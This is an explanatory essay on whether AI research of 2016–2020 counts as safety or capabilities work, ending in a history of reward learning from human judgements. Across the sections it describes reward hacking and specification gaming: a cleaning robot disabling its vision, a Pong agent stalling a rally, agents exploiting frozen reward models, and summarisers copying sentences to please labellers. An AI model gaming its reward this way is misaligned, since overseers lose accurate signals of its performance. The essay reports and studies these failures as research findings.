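# Were they safety or capabilities papers? Labelling the AI research of 2016–2020 in retrospect

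## The papers of 2016–2020 and why people label them

AI safety research is meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to cause serious harm. Capabilities research makes those systems better at tasks in general, such as prediction, reasoning or planning. Until the middle of the 2010s, the best-known warnings about machines smarter than humans came from people outside the field that builds AI, such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers who shared some of those worries began to publish ordinary machine-learning papers with experiments. Companies later used some of the techniques from these papers in commercial chatbots. People still disagree about which of the papers were safety research and which advanced capabilities.

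### Networks, rewards and benchmarks

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, researchers repeatedly feed it examples, measure how well it does, and adjust the parameters so that it does slightly better. The measure of success is called the objective function. It might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go.

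Nobody writes a trained network's rules by hand, so it can score very well and still fail in ways that surprise its makers. Dario Amodei, who had recently moved from Google to the AI laboratory OpenAI, gives an example in Ariel Conn's *Transcript* (2016) of his conversation with the risk researcher Seth Baum. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings of unaccented American speech does terribly on accented or noisy speech.

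In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a room, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. The designer decides what earns reward, and the agent gets none for doing things the designer wanted but didn't specify.

A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). It can write by predicting one word after another. The most important language models of this period were OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

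Finally, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one system with another.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to put worries about advanced AI into this vocabulary. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for that task produces harmful and unexpected results. The researchers saw no need to bring in superintelligent machines, and thought doing so often led to needless speculation.

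Where do accidents come from? Sometimes the designer has written down the wrong objective function. Sometimes the designer could recognise good behaviour but cannot afford to check for it often, because checking takes a person's time. And sometimes the objective is fine, but the system does damage while it is still learning, or because its training data did not prepare it for the world. Amodei and colleagues sorted five problems under these causes and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

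- Avoiding negative side effects (wrong objective): a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across the room knocks over a vase in its path.
- Avoiding reward hacking (wrong objective): a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight (objective too expensive to check): the robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object it finds.
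- Safe exploration (trouble while learning): a robot trying out mopping strategies puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift (training data unlike the real world): a robot that learned its trade on factory floors uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

The problem of side effects illustrates what the translation into machine learning achieved. A person can be told "Don't break things", but a trainable agent needs that instruction expressed as a number. One naive option is to subtract from the robot's reward a penalty d(s_t, s_0), the distance between the present state of the room, s_t, and its state at the start, s_0. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that the robot would then try to prevent every change in the room, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the future that the robot's plan leads to with the future in which the robot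 does nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box, for example, is hardly passive.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested an experiment in which an agent has to move a block in a simple simulated room with many vases. Researchers would rearrange the obstacles in every round and see whether the agent learns to avoid breaking the vases without being told to. They could actually run this experiment, though it is far removed from questions about the fate of humanity.

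Amodei thought this explained the paper's warm reception among AI researchers. Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, told the press that these were "the right people asking the right questions." Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, so his account calls for some caution, but other evidence supports it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treated the five problems as a commonly cited taxonomy and tested three of them against real-world cases.

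Amodei had what he called a tactical disagreement with the people who worried about superintelligence. He did not deny that extreme scenarios might arise, but he wanted to work on problems he could test on existing systems, because researchers can learn from a failed test what to try next. He hoped the answers would carry over to far more powerful systems, and much of the safety work of the next four years depended on the same hope.

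*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that the better researchers understood safety problems, the more useful and important their AI systems would become. It did not present safety as a limit on capability. Work on scalable oversight, for example, can serve both aims. In the conversation with Baum, Amodei observed that nobody would sell a cleaning robot that stops to ask about every object. A robot that needs fewer questions to learn its owner's wishes is less likely to throw out something valuable, and is also a much better product. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), said that progress in AI requires both smarter systems and the prevention of accidents.

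### The groups that published

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, became two of the main publishers of such work. Amodei said in August 2016 that he was already following up the agenda with experiments on real systems at OpenAI. In 2018, DeepMind researchers launched a safety blog, which Vika (2018) announced to the safety community in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. The opening post sorted the field into specification (asking the system for the right thing), robustness (keeping it reliable when conditions change) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same three headings. Both laboratories were also trying to build the most capable AI systems, which is a large part of why their safety papers are contested.

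The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a recommended grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, partly in the hope of establishing AI safety as an academic field. At Oxford, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute published papers jointly with DeepMind.

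MIRI, which had mostly done mathematics and philosophy, also announced a machine-learning agenda in 2016. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents that agenda as a talk. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* recounts that in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it feared they would advance capabilities.

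Smaller groups joined in as well. By December 2020, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* listed seventeen organisations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Not everyone in these groups saw safety and capabilities as separate kinds of research. Pushmeet Kohli, a research leader at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that making AI robust and reliable is part of building AI, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing one. The comparison fits some risks better than others. It suits the risk that a system will fail, since a bridge that falls down is a bad bridge. But many people who worry about advanced AI fear that more capable systems will be more dangerous, and engineers do not usually have that worry about stronger bridges.

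### What hangs on the label

The labels matter partly because donors who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI need some way to compare the groups that ask for their support, and published research is the most visible thing those groups produce. Riedel and Deibel built their database mainly to help such donors. If a group's capabilities papers are counted as safety research, donors will overestimate how much safety research they are funding.

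The label also steers what researchers do next. In a blog post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose title his post shared, as a guide to the research he would be most excited to fund. He also disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of his organisation, which is a good reason not to read his endorsement as an outside verdict. The overlap between the paper's authors and the funder's advisers is also a sign of how small the field was in 2016.

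Laboratories also benefit from the label, because safety papers are evidence that a company takes care. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the paper on Google's research blog as part of being "a responsible steward" of a new technology. Journalists presented it in a similar way, and Amodei recalled headlines along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns." A company would publish safety research whether it was careful or mainly wanted to look careful, so outsiders need some way to judge the papers themselves.

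The sharpest dispute is over the speed of AI progress. Critics charge that safety researchers did much to cause the race they had warned against. *What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes one of the strongest versions of this charge. On this account, self-described alignment researchers (those who try to make AI systems do what people intend) first built larger language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the company Amodei went on to lead. They then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to score well on a model of human judgements. This led to ChatGPT, its rivals and many billions of dollars of new investment in AI. By then, the essay concludes, the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

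Others have made this charge too. When interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes it had made, one common answer was that it had supported the leading AI companies, which led to a race, though the respondents reached no consensus.

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper who went on to work on RLHF at OpenAI, denies this just as bluntly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that RLHF is "just not that important to the bottom line." He argues that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that cruder fixes can deal with many of the obvious faults. A commenter adds that the team behind ChatGPT would pretty obviously have found RLHF, or something equally good, without help from safety researchers. If that is right, the safety researchers' work on RLHF did very little to speed up AI progress.

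These positions differ more on what the papers did than on values. *What just happened?* does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world.

### Labels at the time and labels in hindsight

A label at the time is based on what an informed reader could have known when the paper appeared: its contents, its authors' stated reasons and the state of the field. A label in hindsight also takes into account what happened later. The two labels can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

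In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed several remedies for the problem of scalable oversight, including training a model to predict the reward so that an agent could learn from a small number of expensive human judgements. Their toy example was an agent that learns to play Atari games while seeing its reward only a few times. A reader in 2016 had good reason to label this proposal safety, but companies have since used this kind of predictor, called a reward model, to train their chatbots, so a reader today may well label it capabilities.

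It would be unfair to blame the authors for not foreseeing the chatbot industry. Their running example was a robot, and they thought systems that only output a recommendation to a human user had relatively limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that directly control things in the world. *What just happened?* allows that some of the arguments for building language models may have been good reasoning at the time, but says it is much more likely that people were rationalising what they already wanted to do. Later events alone cannot prove that accusation about motives.

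However, a label given at the time need not be the one the authors chose. An informed reader in 2018 could have disagreed with them, because the worry that safety results might help advance capabilities already existed, and MIRI was withholding its own work because of it. It is therefore too simple to say that nobody could have known, although MIRI's caution does not show that anyone could have identified in advance which papers would matter.

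Retrospective labels also depend on when they are assigned. Riedel and Deibel sorted their papers by motive in December 2020, almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. *What just happened?* looks back on work from the same few years, but from 2026, during the investment boom, and it considers mostly effects. Anyone who reports that a paper "turned out" to be capabilities research should therefore date the judgement as well as the paper.

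## The tests used to tell safety work from capabilities work

People who label these papers rarely spell out a method, but their arguments rely on four tests: why the authors wrote the paper (intent), what other people did with it (downstream use), what would have happened without it (counterfactual impact), and whether its method improves AI systems in general (generality). Each test needs its own kind of evidence, and a paper can count as safety research under one test and as capabilities research under another.

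### Differential progress

Much of this sorting rests on an idea older than the papers. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that nobody can reliably stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers would have to respect the ban, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines and delaying biological weapons. He considered work that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security in most cases.

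Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a general approach to governing innovation in *Differential technology development* (2022). They modelled it on climate policy, where low-emission technologies reduce the harm that older ones do. They suggested delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and favouring three kinds that reduce it: defences, substitutes and safety technologies. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power station. Most AI safety papers of 2016–2020 were meant to provide safety technologies in this sense.

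In a forum post announcing the work, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, the team said it had considered the name "differential progress" but wanted to fit into the academic literature on responsible innovation. The team credited the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although he had named and defined it in 2002. The name changed again for the journal version, Sandbrink's *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

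"Differential progress" is the more convenient term for research papers, which are not quite technologies. It means progress that advances safety more than capabilities, compared with what would have happened anyway. The comparison matters because AI systems may become safer in some respects just by becoming more capable. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) therefore want safety research to make AI safer than it would have been by default.

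None of the four tests measures differential progress on its own. The generality test helps compare a paper's contributions to safety and to capabilities, and the counterfactual test helps establish what would have happened without the paper. The tests of intent and downstream use are easier to apply, which is probably why people use them so often.

### Intent

The intent test sorts papers by whether their authors set out to advance safety or capabilities. Most of the evidence is in a paper's introduction, so readers have it as soon as the paper is published. The authors' other work and funding may provide more evidence.

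Authors write introductions to win over reviewers, however, and may leave out a motive that reviewers would find odd. Riedel and Deibel, who made motive a condition of entry to their database, called judging it "inherently subjective" for roughly this reason. Authors can also exaggerate a safety motive, since some donors fund safety research, and co-authors may have different motives. Even a sincere motive does not change what the method can do once other people have the code.

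### Downstream use

Under the downstream-use test, a paper is capabilities research if other people mainly used it to build more capable systems, and safety research if they mainly used it to make systems less dangerous. The evidence consists of later papers that adopt the method, software that includes it, and companies' accounts of how they trained their products. This evidence builds up over years after publication, and the verdict can always change, because a method that only safety researchers use today may be in a popular product five years from now. Commercial use is the hardest to trace, since companies do not describe everything they do.

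Counting citations is a poor test. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. A researcher may cite a method because she built on it, because her own method outperformed it, or because a reviewer told her to.

A worse problem with the test is that it penalises useful methods. Any method that works well will attract people who want to build products with it, while a safety paper that nobody reads will pass. A company may also use a method it didn't need. If any of three methods would have worked, the company's choice of one is little evidence of what that paper changed.

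### Counterfactual impact

A paper's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Under this test, a paper is capabilities research if it sped up capabilities more than safety, and safety research if it did the reverse. Neither label fits well if the paper changed almost nothing.

This test matters most for the charge that safety researchers sped up the race to build AI. It also has the worst evidence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, though people can look at how close others were to the same result. Sandberg's book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which shares its title with the paper he co-wrote with Sandbrink, describes two patterns from the history of technology. Sometimes several inventors arrive at the same thing almost simultaneously, because the preconditions are in place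 and many people want it. Other inventions are "sleeping beauties", which people know about for a long time before anyone makes the necessary effort. His example is semaphore systems for long-distance messages.

If three groups publish similar AI methods within a year, removing one of them would probably have delayed the method by months at most. If an idea went unused for a decade until one team made it work, that team probably made a larger difference. This evidence starts to appear within months of publication, as rivals publish, but it is never conclusive. A rival group may drop its own version once a paper is out, so a lack of competing papers does not prove that nobody else was close. The people who know best who was close usually have a stake in the answer.

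### Generality

The generality test classifies a paper as capabilities research if its method makes systems generally more capable, and as safety research if it makes them safer without doing so. Hendrycks and Mazeika take "general capabilities" to include a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decisions in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. They call a gain of this kind a capabilities externality when it is a side effect of work on a safety goal.

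Three imaginary models illustrate the difference between safety work and capabilities work. Model B scores higher than model A on some measure of safety but is no more capable in general. Model C scores higher than A on both safety and general capabilities. Model B is the clearer gain because C is also smarter, and greater intelligence has mixed effects. A smarter system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage.

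For this test, researchers run a system with and without the method and compare its scores on a safety measure and on ordinary benchmarks. Anyone with the code can repeat the comparison. Researchers can also make it before they publish, which is an advantage over waiting to see what the method leads to.

The result of a benchmark test depends on which benchmarks people choose, and a method that does nothing for a small network may do a lot for a large one. Benchmarks also miss some contributions, because a paper can persuade a field that an approach is worth pursuing without itself producing a more capable system.

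Many methods are also hard to classify because they affect both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point to pretraining, in which a network learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task. Pretraining makes models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor in several respects. Giving an agent a better model of the world makes it more capable and may also make it less likely to cause unintended damage. Work on safety can also improve capabilities. For example, training a system to satisfy its users will often make it more intelligent, because users prefer smarter systems.

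### Two easy papers

For some papers it doesn't matter which test one uses. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, took up the problem of the robot and the vase at DeepMind. At every step, their agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where r is its reward for the task, s_{t+1} is the state that its action leads to, s′_{t+1} is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The designer has to choose both a baseline and a measure, and Krakovna and colleagues showed how each choice can go wrong.

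Amodei and colleagues had already warned against using the starting state as the baseline, and a simulated sushi restaurant shows why. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent the meal. A baseline in which the agent never did anything causes a different problem. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. The remedy is to compare the present state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, and to follow both versions forward so that delayed damage counts too.

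As for the measure, an obvious choice is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues proposed "relative reachability" instead:

d(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all possible states, and R(x; y) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the more easily the agent can get from x to y. The penalty is therefore the average loss of access to states the agent could have reached from the baseline. In one test, an agent had to move a box that blocked its path, and could either push it permanently into a corner or take a slightly longer route that left the box recoverable. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is pushing the box into the corner, agents with no penalty or with the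 simpler measure scored 0, while agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to learn to control simulated bodies from images alone. On a walking task, an agent that received the exact positions and speeds of its limbs scored 974, while one that used the same algorithm on images scored 33. The reward carried too little information to train the network to interpret images. The natural remedy is to train the network to compress and reconstruct each image as well, but earlier attempts to train both tasks together had been unstable.

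Yarats and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The usual compression method deliberately adds randomness, and the part of the agent that chooses actions kept altering the part that processes images. They removed the randomness and blocked those changes, and the resulting agent matched the best existing methods on six control tasks.

| Test | Krakovna and colleagues | Yarats and colleagues |
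|---|---|---|
| Intent | They set out to design safe agents that avoid unnecessary disruption. | They wanted faster learning from images, for uses such as robotics. |
| Downstream use | Turner and colleagues built another measure of side effects on the idea in 2019. | They released their code for others to build on, and later researchers tested new learning methods against theirs. |
| Counterfactual impact | Others were already studying side effects, so the paper may have changed little. Whatever it brought forward was mainly a way to limit damage. | Several groups were competing on the same tasks, so the paper may have changed little. Whatever it brought forward was mainly faster learning. |
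| Generality | The penalty does not make the agent better at its tasks, and nobody can compute it exactly outside tiny grid worlds. | One method works on all six tasks, and the trained image network also helps with tasks it has not seen. |

There is modest evidence of downstream use for the image method. *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2022), for example, used it as one of several baselines and reported beating all of them. That shows capabilities researchers took the method seriously, but not whether anyone put it into a product.

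Yarats and colleagues also advertised their agent's robustness. When they added coloured balls bouncing around in the background, like the clutter of a robotics lab, their agent performed far better than its rivals. But the paper's stated purpose was to make robots learn better in realistic surroundings, so it would be a mistake to file it under safety. A person sorting papers by keyword might well do so, because robustness was one of DeepMind's three headings for safety research.

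### When the tests conflict

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a small example from their own work of a conflict between intent and effect. With colleagues, they built Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games annotated with the morality of the player's available actions, to measure whether an agent behaves morally while it plays. To run their experiments in reasonable time, they modified a software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. The project was clearly intended as safety work, but the software change helps anyone who works with such models, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list it as a contribution to capabilities research.

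They nevertheless decided that the project as a whole did not advance general capabilities, because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already offered similar gains in speed. In effect, they gave the counterfactual test precedence over the generality test. That seems fair for a minor speed-up, but they were judging their own paper, and almost anyone in a crowded field can claim that others had something just as good.

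The tests conflict more sharply when a safety team builds a more capable system to study its dangers. This is safety research by intent but capabilities research by generality. Hendrycks and Mazeika side with the generality test. They argue that plenty of people are already advancing capabilities, so safety researchers can wait for the results and meanwhile work on neglected problems that do not need them. They advise researchers to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities, and more cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

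The cautious advice would rule out a paper that did a great deal for safety and a little for capabilities, even if the only alternative was a paper that did hardly anything for either. It also assumes that waiting does little harm. If the dangers show up only in the most capable systems, safety researchers who wait may have little time to study them before companies deploy those systems.

The best test depends on why someone wants the label. A donor who wants to predict what a group will do with its next grant has good reason to care about intent. A researcher choosing between projects doesn't yet know what their effects will be, so the generality test will help more. Anyone who claims that a paper did or didn't speed up AI is making a counterfactual claim, and needs evidence about what would have happened without the paper. Downstream use is best treated as only part of that evidence, because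 it shows that people used a method but not that they needed it.

### A head start of 18 months

Counterfactual claims are easier to assess with numbers, even invented ones. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method 18 months before another group would have published the same thing. Suppose also that, during those 18 months, having the method makes general AI progress 2% faster. Eighteen months is about 548 days, so the gain is

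548 days × 0.02 ≈ 11 days.

At the end of the period, the field is 11 days ahead of where it would have been without the paper. From then on, it would have had the method anyway, so it advances at the same pace as it would have without the paper, and every later capability arrives about 11 days sooner.

The subtraction that gives 11 days for the paper's harm also applies to its benefits. Without the paper, the same safety benefits would have come 18 months later. The paper therefore deserves credit only for safer systems during those 18 months and for an earlier start to the research that builds on the method, not for every system that the method ever makes safer. If no system was dangerous enough to matter during that time, only the earlier research counts as a benefit.

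If the method made safety research 10% faster during the head start, safety research would be about 55 days ahead of where it would have been. A dangerous system would arrive 11 days sooner, but the field would have done 44 more days' worth of safety work by then. If the method made safety research only 1% faster, the gain would be about 5 days, and the world would be less prepared than without the paper. On these assumptions, the paper breaks even when it speeds up safety research and capabilities research by the same percentage.

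The argument that "someone else would have done it" reduces both the harm and the benefit that can be attributed to a paper. A defender who uses it to count only 11 days of harm can therefore count only 18 months of benefit. A critic who instead blames the paper for everything companies later built with its method should also credit it with everything the method later made safer.

The calculation rests on assumptions that may well be false. One is that the extra speed ends when the head start does. If early success attracted investors who would never otherwise have come, and AI progress stayed 2% faster for five years, capabilities would arrive about 37 days sooner. Another is that the two worlds end up the same. Sandberg lists several ways in which the order of inventions can have lasting effects. An early technology may draw investment away from its rivals, set the standard for its successors,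 or shape public attitudes and regulation. In such cases, neither the harm nor the benefit would be limited by the 18 months.

The answer depends most on the 2% figure. At 20%, the 11 days would become 110. Christiano has made this general kind of estimate for his own work on RLHF, but nobody can measure the percentage directly.

### Hindsight bias and unforeseen uses

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once you know how something turned out, that the outcome was more predictable than it was. It can distort these labels in opposite directions, and people can pick whichever suits their case. A reader who knows that chatbot companies use reward models will find it easy to believe both that the authors should have foreseen this, which makes them look more responsible, and that somebody was bound to invent reward models, which makes their work look less important.

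Selection makes the bias worse, because people go back to the papers that became important. Amodei and colleagues proposed several approaches to scalable oversight, but people now argue mostly about the one that companies adopted. Judging how foreseeable its success was would require looking at all the approaches as they appeared at the time, including the unsuccessful ones.

A label given at the time depends on what people then believed to be dangerous, as well as on what they could predict about a method's uses, and opinions about danger have changed. In the passage where he introduced differential technological development, Bostrom wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable". He thought that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. A reader who sorted papers by that standard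 in 2002 might have counted faster progress in AI as a gain for safety.

When judging whether authors should answer for uses they did not foresee, it helps to separate the kind of use from its scale. Sandberg observes that the airplane obviously made bombing possible. Nuclear weapons also had an obvious use, but their wider effects on international conflict were much harder to predict. Similarly, a researcher who publishes a method for training agents to follow human judgements can expect companies to want products that do what their customers ask, but that does not mean she could have predicted the size of the chatbot industry.

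A fair standard would hold authors responsible only for uses that an informed reader could have named at the time. This includes uses the authors never considered, since they could have learned of them by asking. A paper may still have brought capabilities forward even if nobody deserves blame for it.

The standard is hard to apply because a technology's effects are hardest to foresee when foresight would be most useful. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that the people affected by a technology rarely know about it while they could still do most to shape it. Sandbrink and colleagues acknowledge that their approach requires someone to anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, but they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

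Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 guide includes a questionnaire for safety papers. Authors explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, describe one way it could hasten capabilities or the risks themselves, and tick boxes for warning signs, such as progress on tasks that capabilities researchers usually study. Authors have an interest in giving flattering answers, but their predictions are written down and dated, so later readers can check them. The questionnaire came too late for the papers of 2016–2020, so readers have to reconstruct what was foreseeable from those papers and from what other people wrote about them at the time.

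## Reward learning from human judgements: what the papers did

In 2017, Amodei and Paul Christiano worked with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind to test the reward model that they and their co-authors had proposed in 2016. Three more papers developed the method by 2020, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT in 2022.

### How the method works

Suppose someone wants a robot to scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a suitable reward in terms of the robot's sensor readings. A person could demonstrate the task, but that helps little if the robot's body is very different from a human's. A person could also watch the robot and reward it directly, but reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience.

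Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and trained a network to stand in for them the rest of the time. The method has four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. She can also call them equally good, or decline to compare them.
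3. Training adjusts the reward model, the network that scores behaviour, until its scores fit the choices people have made.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to collect high scores from the reward model.

The steps run side by side, so people keep judging new behaviour as the agent changes.

The third step needs a link between scores, which are numbers, and choices, which are not. If the reward model gives clip A a total score of r_A and clip B a total of r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

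P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. Since exp(1.5) is about 4.48 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, the probability is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

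The penalty for each comparison is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the person's choice. If she picked A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), about 0.31. If she picked B, it is −ln(0.27), about 1.31, and training shifts the scores more strongly to reduce it.

People sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. They asked for comparisons because they found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

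### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first chose tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure results. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents given the true reward, although each result with human judges came from a single training run.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent beat one trained on the real score with the same kind of algorithm. An agent trying random moves rarely overtakes a car, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

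The researchers then trained behaviour for which they had no reward function. They used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. They made these comparisons themselves, whereas most of the earlier judging had been done by paid contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) estimated that training an agent on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage. The paper cited several earlier groups that had already trained agents on human ratings or rankings. Its contribution was to make this approach cheap enough for large neural networks and much harder tasks.

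The method could fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal. Asking people for new judgements during training helps, because they can rate this behaviour poorly once it appears.

### A research programme at DeepMind

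*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a long-term plan, based on reward learning, for creating agents that do what their users intend. It divided the problem into learning a reward model of what the user wants and using reinforcement learning to train an agent to achieve it.

The plan assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, finding a route through a large network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start can take an enormous amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question may be as hard as giving it, but Leike and colleagues thought judging would again be easier if the user also asked for an explanation.

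Some results are too long or too technical for a person to judge unaided. If an agent writes fantasy novels, for example, someone has to read a whole novel to make each judgement. Leike and colleagues proposed first training simpler agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar or assess character development. People would train these assistants by the same method, then use their help to judge the novels. The process, which Leike and colleagues called recursive reward modelling, could be repeated, with each generation of agents helping people to train a more capable one. They did not know whether small errors by the early assistants would grow into large ones later, and they stressed that the whole plan might fail.

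They also called reward hacking "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They reproduced a result from earlier Atari experiments in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

One of their requirements was that aligned agents cost no more and perform no worse than other agents, since developers would otherwise have a reason to build unaligned ones. This is sensible as safety strategy, but it matters a good deal for the labels, because a method that meets the requirement will also attract companies that do not care about safety.

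### The first language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method at OpenAI to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The human judges, known as labellers, now chose the best of four pieces of text.

Language models needed a restraint that the robots had not. A reward model has seen only fairly normal text, so its scores mean little for text of a very different kind, and a system in search of high scores may drift into gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained the system on a modified reward:

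R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the text the system writes, and r is the reward model's score. The original model gives the text a probability of ρ(y|x), the system in training gives it π(y|x), and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the system in training makes some text ten times as likely as the original model did, the penalty for that text is about 2.3β. The system therefore benefits from moving away from ordinary language only where its score rises by more than the penalty.

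In the first two tasks, the system had to continue a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way. With only 5,000 human choices to learn from, it produced text that labellers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. With 60,000 human choices for each, the systems became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They skipped the greetings at the top of a post and then copied whole sentences. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% in their news summaries. Labellers preferred the systems' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts, but they liked the first three sentences of the post slightly better.

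The researchers had told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and a hurried labeller can check it quickly. The system learned what the labellers rewarded, but this was not what the researchers had wanted. When choosing among four candidates, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers less than half of the time.

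A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty for strange text. The model still wrote fluently, but it was now being trained to get the lowest possible rating. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished.

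### Better summaries

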